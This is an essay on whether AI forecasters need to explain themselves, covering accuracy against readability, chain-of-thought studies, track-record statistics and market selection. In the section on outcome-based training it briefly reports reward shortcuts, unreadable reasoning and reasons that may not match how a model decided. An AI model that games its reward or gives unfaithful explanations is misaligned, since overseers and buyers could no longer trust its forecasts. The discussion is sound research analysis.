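Rudin's argument is a good reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. A Rashomon set can be large and contain only opaque models, and finding the best short list of rules can take a lot of computation. Models in the same set are about equally accurate, but they can rely on different factors and disagree about individual cases. So although a readable model shows faithfully how it arrived at its forecast, its user shouldn't assume that the factors it uses are the causes of the event.

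INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports that researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp found a readable model could be used "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of nearly 100 datasets, in fields such as pricing, bankruptcy and medical diagnosis. According to the article, COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, was no more accurate than a model using only age and criminal history.

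The detailed results of the comparison are less favorable to readable models. The researchers used 90 datasets, each with two possible outcomes to predict, and limited the readable models to seven elements, such as seven rules or seven weighted factors. The opaque models included neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The best opaque model beat the best readable one on 69% of the datasets, as measured by the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. That is almost the reverse of the popular claim, which may be based on plain accuracy or on counting small losses as no loss, but the article doesn't explain the figure.

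The size of the gaps matters more to a buyer than the number of wins. On most datasets the gap was small, but on a few the opaque model was far ahead, and on a few others the readable model was. The comparison slightly favored the opaque models, because the researchers picked each side's best model by its score on the test data and had more opaque models to pick from. The opaque models' lead tended to be larger when the two outcomes were hard to separate with a simple weighted sum, and smaller when more of the data was irrelevant, which fits the argument about noise.

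The researchers also trained readable models to imitate the best opaque model instead of learning from the outcomes directly. Where the opaque model was more accurate, these imitators did better on average than ordinary readable models, perhaps because the opaque model had already filtered out some of the noise. An organisation that wants a readable model may therefore benefit from building an opaque one first.

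This comparison covered only data in tables, not images, sound or text, where many researchers think the lead of opaque models is too large to close. It also used a random split of the cases, while a forecaster has to learn from past events and predict later ones. AI forecasters work largely from news articles, so these results are a poor guide to whether a short formula could replace them.

### Whether written reasoning improves forecasts

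A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a probability. If this makes the forecast more accurate, a buyer who wants reasons gives up no accuracy to get them, although the reasons may not reflect how the model reached its forecast.

Simply asking a model to reason seems to do little for its accuracy. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tests more than thirty ways of wording the request for a forecast. Telling the model to use a chain of thought improved the Brier score by 0.011, too little to distinguish from chance. Telling it to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from prior odds and updating them on the evidence, worsened the score by 0.03.

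Models trained to reason benefit from it more reliably. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models compared research ideas and predicted which would succeed. Alibaba's Qwen3 gained about 5 percentage points when it used its built-in reasoning mode, and OpenAI's GPT-5 improved when it was allowed to reason for longer, though each increase helped less. Meta's Llama 3.1 was prompted to reason rather than trained to, and its accuracy fell from 30.02% to 27.38%. Scores that low suggest it struggled with the task itself, so the fall is weak evidence against reasoning.

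The same researchers came close to measuring directly how much accuracy a model loses by explaining. They trained one version of Qwen3 to answer at once and four to reason first, then tested all five on comparisons compiled by another team. The version that answered at once got 63.43% right. The four reasoning versions scored between 56.46% and 67.49%, two of them above 63.43% and two below. Accuracy seems to have depended more on how the researchers trained the model to reason than on whether it reasoned.

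*FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays world events and scores an AI's forecasts of them, reports a larger benefit. The researchers ran GPT 5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort. Its Brier-based score improved up to the "high" level and then levelled off. With no reasoning, its probabilities were extremely poor, while its accuracy in picking the right answer suffered less. The researchers concluded that reasoning is important for calibration. But extra effort also helps the model search for information, so some of the gain may come from better searching rather than from writing out reasons.

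*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) held the information fixed and compared a model's answers with and without a chain of thought. On 67% of the test questions, the model's immediate answer was the one it most often gave after reasoning. Reasoning made the model slightly more accurate, mainly on questions that were hard but answerable. Its stated confidence was about the same either way. That is hard to reconcile with the calibration result from *FutureSim*, unless much of GPT 5.5's improvement came from better searching.

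If a chain of thought mostly confirms an answer the model would have given anyway, a seller could leave it out with little loss of accuracy. That would save computing time but wouldn't improve the forecasts. These tests therefore show no clear gain in accuracy when a language model leaves out its reasons.

### What training on outcomes does to the reasoning

Unexplained forecasts could still gain a lead if the training that produces the most accurate forecasters also makes their reasoning unreadable. Developers can train a forecaster on past questions by rewarding it only for how close its probability comes to the outcome. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes models trained this way on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. The best system combined seven runs and reached a Brier score of 0.190, significantly better than those of much larger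 models. In simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket, it made a $52 profit, a 10% return.

A reward based only on the final number does not penalize a model for writing text that no one can follow. The model can also earn the reward by luck, because a careless guess about a yes-or-no event is often right, whereas a faulty proof seldom reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, warned that a model can therefore collect rewards without learning to reason properly, and suggested adding other rewards and subquestions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding outcomes alone may reinforce shortcuts, and discusses also scoring the research process against written criteria. Both papers infer these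 risks from how the reward works, which is weaker evidence than measuring how readable a forecaster's reasoning stays as its accuracy improves.

Mathematics and programming provide more direct evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly by rewarding correct answers. The company reported that the model's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly.

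If forecasting turns out the same way, requiring readable reasoning will make forecasts slightly less accurate. A seller who wanted to avoid that loss could have a second model rewrite the reasoning in plain English, but the client would then have to trust that the rewrite was faithful.

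## Whether a track record shows who is more accurate

Buyers can choose the most accurate forecaster only if they can tell which one it is. Track records reveal large differences in accuracy, but they are much worse at revealing small ones, and a seller can sometimes build a good record without much skill. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from the research organisation Forethought, is more optimistic and predicts that powerful forecasting tools will win users by building an impressive track record that is easy to read.

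### How many questions a comparison takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions. A buyer can subtract one's Brier score from the other's on each question and average the results, so that hard questions don't count against either of them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions such a comparison needs. In its simplest form it is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²,

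where d is the true gap between the forecasters' average scores and s is the standard deviation of the difference from one question to the next. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the forecasters are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

The size of s depends mainly on how much the forecasters disagree. If they give an event probabilities a and b, and X is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, their scores differ by

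(a − X)² − (b − X)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2X).

The outcome therefore shifts the difference up or down by 2(a − b). MacKay (2025) used this in *Who has the best probabilities?* to show that luck in the outcomes contributes no more to s than the typical distance between the two forecasters' probabilities. If the probabilities are typically 15 percentage points apart, s is at most about 0.15.

A rough measured value of s comes from Dominus, who compared superforecasters with the market price on 57 ForecastBench questions. The margin of error he reported implies that s was about 0.065. It was low partly because the superforecasters had seen a market price and often stayed close to it.

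| Standard deviation of the difference (s) | Questions to detect a gap of 0.01 | Questions to detect a gap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1,760 | 440 |
| 0.065 | 330 | 80 |

Halving the gap between two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed to tell which is more accurate. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can be outscored over a small number of questions. MacKay calculated that, when the true probabilities are close to 50%, a rival whose forecasts are always off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of outscoring this forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400.

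MacKay had this kind of luck himself in 2010, when he won his mathematics department's World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches. By his own rule of thumb, only a margin above 0.02 would have shown that he was the best. The runner-up, his head of department, had copied the bookmakers' odds.

The formula holds only if the questions are independent, but real questions often come in groups. A forecaster who misjudges an election may also get the turnout, the new cabinet and the currency wrong. If there are m questions about each event, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of r, the buyer needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,760 questions become about 9,700. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the true margin of error was three times the margin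 calculated by ignoring these groups, which is equivalent to having one-ninth as many questions.

Finding out which of two forecasters is better can take years, even in baseball, where there are games almost every day. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) compared Las Vegas betting odds with FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for 25,165 games between 2010 and 2019. The odds were better on average, but this became clear only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. Their method remains valid however often someone checks the results, but it needs more data than a single test at the end. A buyer who checks a leaderboard every week needs such a method, because someone who keeps checking an ordinary test will eventually see a false lead.

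Most questions that matter to governments resolve far more slowly. At 100 independent questions a year, a forecaster would need more than 17 years to answer 1,760. AI developers replace their models much faster, so a long record mostly covers models no longer in use. The available record also overrepresents questions that resolve quickly. Good Judgment noted in April that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

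### Large gaps and small ones

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and Halawi, 2024) needed only 200 questions to show that expert forecasters were better than the best language model of the time, because the gap was large. By chance alone, a lead that large would have appeared less than once in 1,000 such comparisons.

The recent claims of parity rest on weaker evidence, because a test can fail to find a difference if it is too small. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute calculated p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those of xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the forecasters were equally accurate, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before claiming a difference. These values are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either side.

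Metaculus's contests have the same limitation. According to a summary of its results, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the professionals led the bots by 11.3 points a question in the third quarter of 2024, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 21.8. In spring 2026 the professionals led by 1.25 points. If the margin of error was similar, their true lead could have been ten points, or they could have been about nine points behind.

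A defender of the market-selection argument can reply that if 1,000 questions can't show which of two forecasters is more accurate, a buyer who picks the worse one usually loses little. This reply is good when the stakes are similar across questions. It is weaker in trading, where small edges add up, and for a government that mainly wants warning of rare disasters.

### Why the winner may not be the best

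Finding the best of several hundred forecasters is harder than finding the better of two. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions with 300 entrants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. When two entrants' typical errors differed by 5 points, the more accurate one outscored the other about three times in four. Yet the very best never won the whole tournament, and the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant.

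The best entrants in this simulation all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Entrants with errors of around 10 points did worse on average, but their scores varied more. There were enough of them that a few, by luck, erred towards what happened on most questions.

The effect weakened when Aldous made even the best entrants inaccurate. He also assumed that the entrants' errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and often make the same mistakes. Even so, a single first place is poor evidence of skill. Repeated success is better evidence, and superforecasters earned their reputation by staying accurate for two more years across hundreds of questions.

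Prizes make the problem worse. The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, but MacKay pointed out that a prize for first place does not. An entrant in third place near the end of a tournament has a better chance of winning if they change a 55% forecast to 100%. A startup that needs to top a leaderboard to attract customers has a similar incentive to exaggerate.

### What copying the market price would score

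A forecaster can also earn a good score by repeating what others already know. ForecastBench gives entrants a market price for its market questions, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Dominus calculated what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged, using the benchmark's own scoring rule and 423,396 resolved forecasts.

On each question, the rule subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. If the average result is a, the published score is

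100 × (1 − √(C + a)),

where C is the market's own average Brier score, about 0.077 in August 2026. The subtraction uses the market price on the day forecasts were due. The older price shown to entrants was slightly less accurate, by about 0.0076, so an entrant who copied it would score 70.93. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

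Dominus tested 527 entries and found that none reliably beat the market and 442 were significantly worse. Before he corrected for the number of tests, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median clearly beat it, and he calculated that luck alone would produce about two such results. He argued that these two deserve a more lenient test because other people had singled them out before his analysis. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human comparison group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high score on the same benchmark.

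This test was stricter than Dominus's summary suggests. It compared entrants with the newer price, not the older one they had been shown, so some may have added something to the information they received. But an AI that can search the web could have looked up the newer price.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), an unreviewed paper from Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion about AI from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It also reports that superforecasters added about ten times as much information as the AI models, but that comparison is based on only one round of human forecasts.

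These results matter most to buyers whose questions have no market price. ForecastBench runs its own simple models, which cannot read the news, with and without the market price. They typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always saying 50%. More capable systems do their own research and probably depend less on the price. Still, a ministry asking about an obscure border dispute can't assume that a system with a high score on market questions will do as well on its question.

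Even the published scores are easy to misread. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts and their advantage over the market did not change. It fell because the market had done worse on newly resolved questions, which raised C. A buyer who compared the superforecasters' April score with Cassi's August score would have ranked the superforecasters higher, although Cassi was a point ahead when both scores were taken from the same day.

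### How someone who knows nothing can pass a test

A buyer might accept any forecaster whose record meets a fixed standard, such as good calibration, instead of comparing rivals. In a 1998 article in *Biometrika*, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can be well calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does.

A forecaster can make himself well calibrated by choosing at random between neighboring probabilities. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days when he said 40%, but on fewer than 50% of the days when he said 50%. If it rains tomorrow, his record will get worse if he says 40% and better if he says 50%. If it stays dry, the reverse is true. By choosing between the two numbers with the right odds, he can keep his errors from building up in either case. With finer steps between the probabilities, he can make his calibration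 as good as he likes.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes well beyond calibration. If a test is based on a limited number of outcomes, and someone who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass it, then an ignorant forecaster who knows how the test works can almost certainly pass it too. In 2008 Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests with no fixed end date, as long as the verdict at any time depends only on the forecasts and outcomes so far.

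An ignorant forecaster can pass such tests because the buyer doesn't know the truth, so the test has to pass an honest expert under every possible pattern of events. If the ignorant forecaster knew how likely each pattern was, he could work out forecasts that would pass. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, then implies that he has a single random strategy that works for every pattern.

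A buyer can learn much more by comparing two experts than by testing one alone, as Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein showed in 2008. Suppose expert A knows the true probabilities and expert B does not. For each expert, the buyer multiplies the probabilities that expert gave to the events that happened, then divides B's product by A's. The ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never rises, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Over time it falls towards zero unless B's forecasts become almost the same as A's, in which case the buyer loses little by choosing either.

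This preserves most of the market-selection argument, which only requires buyers to find the better of several rivals. But if neither expert is well informed, the comparison may just pick the luckier one. The rivals also have to answer the same questions at the same time. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls for such a contest between AI and superforecasters, with the same rules and information for both, and says that no leading AI company has accepted its invitation. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the request is sound.

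### Hiding rare losses

Investors have long had a similar problem with fund managers. In a 2010 article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed how a manager with no skill can imitate a skilled one. For example, he can put his clients' money into a bet that each year has a 90% chance of gaining 11% and a 10% chance of losing everything. On average the bet earns almost nothing. But about 59% of managers who make this bet every year will get through five years without a loss, and their records will look excellent.

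Foster and Young proved that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Delaying bonuses or taking them back after a loss doesn't solve the problem unless investors can also see what the manager holds.

A forecaster can do much the same by ignoring unlikely disasters. Suppose 30 possible crises each have an independent 2% chance of happening. A forecaster who gives every one 0% has a 55% chance of finishing with a perfect score, ahead of a rival who correctly says 2%. Even if a crisis occurs, their Brier scores on that question barely differ, with a penalty of 1 for the first forecaster and 0.96 for the rival. A logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalizes the forecaster who said 0% infinitely, but only once a crisis occurs.

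Here an explanation gives buyers information that the record doesn't. A client who sees that a forecaster treats quiet years as proof of safety can object before the crisis, just as an investor who sees the fund's bets can withdraw in time.

### Whether past reliability justifies reliance

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argued that a good record is not enough to justify scientists in relying on neural networks that nobody understands. The record of neural networks in general doesn't help, because researchers rarely publish failures. A particular network's record is better evidence, but it usually comes from test cases drawn from the same source as the training data.

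Duede worried that many different networks can do equally well on such a test and then behave very differently in use. Extreme cases are also common in many fields, so even a large test may leave out the ones that matter. Scientists could discard the unreliable networks if they could see how each one worked, but they usually can't. He accepted that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but thought the justification must come from something besides past success.

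Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended relying on opaque systems in a 2018 article on computer simulations. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people can justifiably believe a simulation's results if a reliable process produces them, even if nobody can follow every step. They counted a history of success as one sign of reliability, along with checks on the code and on its fit with the real world, tests of whether results hold under small changes in the assumptions, and the judgment of experts who built and used the simulation.

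On both views, a track record alone is not enough. The two views differ over whether outside checks can replace an understanding of the process. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, thinks they largely can, because people's minds are opaque too. A radiologist can point to the signs of disease in a scan, describe her training and cite her past accuracy, but she can't be sure that nothing else influenced her diagnosis. If trust required full transparency, nobody could trust her either. But Peters also thinks reliability alone is not enough, and he wants opaque systems to come with reasonably faithful explanations.

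Superforecasters fit Peters's argument well, since people trust them largely for their scores. Part of Duede's criticism doesn't apply to a live forecasting record, because the forecaster commits to its answers before real events test them. His point about extreme cases still applies, because a record from peaceful years contains few wars.

### What buyers can use when records are thin

Buyers with too few resolved questions often test a forecaster on past events. This can provide thousands of results in a day, but a language model may have been trained on text that reports the outcome, or may find it in a search. Telling the model to ignore that information doesn't work well. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore the answers they had and models that didn't have them.

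The same summary describes *AIA Forecaster* (2025) as the most careful of the reports that claim parity based on past questions. The system scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found that 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. Even without leaks, it would take about 3,700 independent questions to confirm a gap of 0.003 if s were 0.065. The developers also tested the system on 64 live markets, but acknowledged that these were too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date, which would make tests on later events much more trustworthy.

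Another option, which doesn't require any outcomes, is to check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. If an AI gives a 10% chance of war by June and a 7% chance of war by December, at least one of those numbers is wrong. If it gives two rival candidates a 60% chance each, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each candidate for 60 cents. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used the size of such guaranteed profits to measure inconsistency, and found that more consistent AI forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores. But consistency can't establish accuracy, because a forecaster that works from one mistaken theory can be perfectly consistent.

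Agreement between several AI forecasters is also weak evidence of accuracy. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) examines a panel of AI systems that predicted market returns. Overall, the panel was about as accurate as a forecast that always predicted no change. The panel's errors were larger when the systems disagreed more, but the no-change forecast's errors grew in nearly the same way, so disagreement was mostly a sign of a volatile market.

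Rationales can reveal specific faults before any question resolves. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one bot lost 80 points on a single question because it confused its units, and that others treated open questions as already settled. A reader could catch either mistake in a written rationale, but not always in a bare probability. Overall skill is harder to judge from rationales. In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), researchers trained software to tell the best human forecasters from the worst by the language of their rationales. That approach is less promising for AI, because a language model can write like a careful analyst even when its forecasts are poor.

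## How competition rewards accurate forecasts

Even if buyers can't tell which forecaster is most accurate, competition may still select for accurate forecasts by putting firms that rely on bad ones out of business.

Economists developed this idea in the 1950s while arguing about whether firms maximize profits. Critics had objected that managers lack the information and tools to do the textbook calculations. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, and that it doesn't matter "through what process of reasoning or motivation" the survivors succeeded. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that a business will prosper and expand if it happens to act as a rational, well-informed owner would. Economists could therefore predict what firms do by treating them as if they had made the calculations.

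The argument that competition rewards accurate forecasts does not depend on explanations, even when people make the forecasts. A shopkeeper who orders the right amount of stock on a hunch does as well as one who orders the same amount after studying demand or copying the figure from an AI.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes Alchian's comparison of competition to a race, in which the prize goes to the fastest runner even if everyone is loafing. The winning firm therefore may not be the best possible one. If every firm uses mediocre forecasts, competition favors the firm whose forecasts are least mediocre. Competition can reward a better forecaster only after some firm starts using it.

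### Two bettors and one event

*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) uses a betting model to show how money moves towards accurate forecasters. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening in every round. Anna believes this, Ben believes the chance is 60%, and each starts with $100. Every round they spend all their money on tickets. A "yes" ticket pays $1 if the event happens, and a "no" ticket pays $1 if it doesn't. They divide their money in proportion to their beliefs, so in the first round Anna spends $70 on yes and $30 on no, while Ben spends $60 and $40. Gamblers call this the Kelly rule, and it makes a bettor's wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run if the beliefs are right.

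The price of a yes ticket works out as the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, which is 65 cents in the first round. If the event happens, Anna ends the round with $107.69 and Ben with $92.31, a ratio of 7 to 6. If it doesn't, she has $85.71 and he has $114.29, a ratio of 3 to 4. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 7/6 or 3/4, and the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

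0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.022.

After 100 rounds, Anna typically has almost nine times as much money as Ben. She doesn't need to know why the event happens.

An observer who starts out thinking the two bettors equally likely to be right could reach the same numbers with Bayes' rule, without any betting. She would multiply the odds in Anna's favor by 0.7/0.6 whenever the event happened and by 0.3/0.4 whenever it didn't. Her probability that Anna is right would therefore always equal Anna's share of the money. The ticket price equals the observer's forecast for the next round, and it reaches 69 cents when Anna holds nine-tenths of the money. Blume and Easley conclude that the market learns as a Bayesian would, although neither bettor ever changes their mind.

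Competition identifies the better forecaster no faster than careful scorekeeping does, because both rely on the same outcomes. Ben has about a 16% chance of being richer than Anna after 100 rounds and about a 2% chance after 400. If Ben's forecast were 69% instead of 60%, Anna would typically need more than 9,000 rounds to build the same lead.

The speed depends on a quantity called relative entropy, which measures how far a belief q is from the true probability p:

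I(q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Relative entropy is zero when the belief is exactly right. For small errors it is close to (p − q)² / (2p(1 − p)), so halving the error makes the money move about a quarter as fast. If both bettors are wrong, the one with the smaller relative entropy wins, and the logarithm of the wealth ratio grows by the difference between their relative entropies.

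This can make the market price less accurate. Suppose Ben, who believes 60%, bets against Carla, who believes 80%. With equal wealth, their average belief is 70%, so the market starts at the correct price of 70 cents. But Ben's relative entropy is lower (0.022 against Carla's 0.028), so he gradually takes her money and the price falls towards 60 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the general problem that a market that selects the most accurate trader loses the accuracy it could have gained by balancing opposite biases. The paper looks for conditions under which the market avoids this loss, in a model where some traders let the market's consensus influence their beliefs.

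### What economists have proved

Anna and Ben both follow a fixed betting rule, whereas Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He found that among equally patient traders, accurate forecasters prosper most and drive out inaccurate ones.

Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible outcome at every date. They proved that only patience and beliefs determine who survives, so a cautious trader and a bold one have the same prospects if they are equally patient and accurate. The result also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed limits, because attitudes to risk can affect survival in an economy that grows without limit.

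The proof relies on each trader buying claims on the futures he thinks likely and paying for them by selling claims on the futures he thinks unlikely. Over a long enough period, events happen about as often as the accurate trader expected. By then, the other traders have sold most of their claims on the future that occurred.

Blume and Easley also compared traders who learn the probabilities from experience. If every trader's set of possibilities includes the truth, the trader with fewer unknown quantities to estimate does better, because the others lose money while they are learning. The advantage builds slowly, and the wealth of a trader with one extra quantity to estimate falls behind roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. A readable model with a few factors could therefore beat a more flexible opaque one if those factors are enough to describe the event, but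 otherwise the flexible model will eventually win.

### How accurate traders can lose

An accurate trader can lose to a more patient one. Blume and Easley combine the two qualities in a survival index,

s = ln β − I(q),

where β is the value a trader puts on a dollar in the next round compared with a dollar now. Traders whose index is below the highest one eventually lose nearly everything. In the betting model, a trader with a β of 0.95 spends 5% of her wealth each round and bets the rest. If Anna does this while Ben spends only 2%, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.042. Ben ends up with nearly all the money, and the price settles at his mistaken 60 cents.

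Firms can fail in a similar way by paying their owners too much. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost certainly go bankrupt eventually, because they don't keep enough in reserve to survive a run of losses. Firms that follow other rules have a chance of surviving forever.

Accurate traders can also lose when markets are incomplete, because they may have no way to bet against people who are wrong. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, the only asset doubles savers' money each round. One trader knows this, but another thinks it triples their money, and so saves more. The accurate trader starts with half of the pair's wealth and has about 2.5% of it nine rounds later. If the two could bet on whether the asset would double or triple, the optimist would lose those bets, and their share of the wealth would shrink toward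 zero. Blume and Easley accept that the example is contrived.

Most business forecasts are more like this example than like Anna and Ben's bets. A manager who correctly expects weak demand for a product can decline to build a factory, but usually can't bet against a rival who builds one. If demand is merely adequate, the rival may grow larger because he invested more. However, Sandroni pointed out that even in incomplete markets, accurate traders who follow the Kelly rule still have an advantage.

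Better information may also cost more than it earns. Mailath and Sandroni (2000) showed in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* that how traders gather information affects their chances of survival, and that the effect depends on the kind of information. In a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba, informed traders pay for their information, and uninformed traders survive alongside them. When prices reveal much of what informed traders know, others can learn it for free. Investors who never buy an AI forecast could therefore benefit from AI forecasters by trading at prices that the AIs' bets have already corrected.

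### AI traders on prediction markets

Prediction markets closely resemble the betting model. They sell tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, and traders who misjudge the chances tend to lose money to those who don't. Several AI companies have cited their trading profits as evidence of accuracy.

One of the founders behind Preseen said his AI had turned $35 into about $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Hindustan Times put the total at $1.94 million and called it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. He would have had to double his money about every two weeks.

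That doesn't require extraordinary foresight. If he found tickets priced at 60 cents when the true chance was 70%, and sized his bets by the Kelly rule, his wealth would typically grow by about 2.2% a bet. About 500 of these bets, made one after another, would turn $35 into $1.94 million, ignoring fees. That is two or three bets a day, which is plausible for an AI that can search hundreds of markets a week.

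Even a profit this large could be luck. At fair prices, a gambler has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying his money that many times. But if a million people each gambled $35 as boldly as possible, about 18 of them would succeed. The public hears about the winners, while people who lost using similar strategies have little reason to say so. A record of many separate winning bets would be much better evidence of skill than the final total.

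People who aren't known for AI have also made large profits. In an interview, Kalshi described the "seven-figure run" of a full-time trader called Iabvek, who had backed Zohran Mamdani in New York's Democratic primary when most people expected Andrew Cuomo to win. The Currency's *Why almost everyone loses except a few sharks on prediction markets*, a Wall Street Journal article, describes an unemployed cook who borrowed money to bet. He turned about $2,000 into nearly $8,000 by betting on snowfall in Detroit, and then into $41,000 by trading on sports using a strategy he had developed with AI's help. The newspaper checked these figures against his account records. At $41,000, he had about 20 times his starting money, but his results alone couldn't have shown how much of that was due to skill.

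It is also unclear how much we can learn from the Preseen founder's profit about the product his company now sells. Alexander credited the founder's AI, but South Park Commons, a Preseen investor, credits the founder himself and says he made the money "before any of this was a company". Both Preseen and its investor benefit when potential customers hear the story.

Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again in another seven months. The founder said no, because Kalshi has a limited amount of easy money, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left. The betting model explains why profits shrink like this. An accurate forecaster earns less as its bets correct the price. In the first round, when the price is 65 cents, Anna's wealth typically grows by about 0.6%. Once she holds nine-tenths of the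 money and the price is 69 cents, it grows by about 0.02% per round.

FutureSearch's results are less dramatic. Its Kalshi portfolio was worth $100,000 in June 2026 and had gained 6% by September, according to the Hindustan Times. A gain of that size could easily be luck. If a trader made 100 independent bets of $1,000 at fair, even odds, chance alone would typically move the total by about $10,000 in either direction, more than FutureSearch's $6,000 gain.

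The company also claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, whose returns aren't supposed to depend on whether the whole market rises or falls. Alexander relayed this claim in Astral Codex Ten and noted that the result could be luck, but he believed the claim partly because the company reported similar success on Kalshi and Polymarket.

Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch, is cautious about such evidence even though his company sells forecasts. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he said that the company had made hundreds of trades, but that its profits fluctuated wildly and the sample was small. The stock rankings it published in August 2025 looked extremely good ten months later, but he pointed out that this only showed how good its forecasts had been ten months earlier, which isn't what most customers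 want to know.

Schwarz also doubted that profits show who forecasts best. He said most AIs making money on Polymarket weren't predicting events any better than other traders. Some earn small margins by always offering to buy and sell, some exploit price differences between markets, and others trade on news a moment before everyone else. One hedge fund he spoke to tried to judge within 300 seconds of breaking news whether Bitcoin's price would become more volatile. A fund like that needs to be right sooner than its rivals, so its profits are weak evidence of how well it would forecast an election a year away.

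### Trusting the AI that takes the others' money

Alexander still thinks that prediction markets could show people which AI to trust. He imagined two people whose AIs disagree about whether a politician would be a good president, perhaps because a company or government has biased one of the AIs. He argued that people should rely on "the AI that takes the other AIs' money in the prediction markets", no matter how well developers had prepared their AIs for benchmarks. Or they could use the market price instead of choosing an AI.

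This turns the market-selection argument into advice for buyers, and it doesn't require any of the AIs to explain its forecasts. It also improves on ordinary track records in some ways, because traders have to commit before the outcome is known and their rivals can bet on the same questions at the same time. Exaggerating its probabilities may help a startup win a tournament, but in a market it should lose money on average by doing so.

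The proposal would work best if the public could see every account a company used. Otherwise, a company could open ten accounts, take different risks with each and advertise only the one that made money. Even with a single public account, a company could seem skilled for years by making bets that usually earn small profits but occasionally lose everything. Buyers would also need to separate profits made by forecasting from profits made by trading quickly. They would have to adjust for how much money each AI had to bet, since an AI with more money can earn more with the same accuracy.

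Prediction markets are also limited by the questions they cover. In early 2026, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. An AI could profit from betting on football and still forecast sanctions poorly. A market cannot settle whether someone would be a "great president" unless people first agree on how to measure it.

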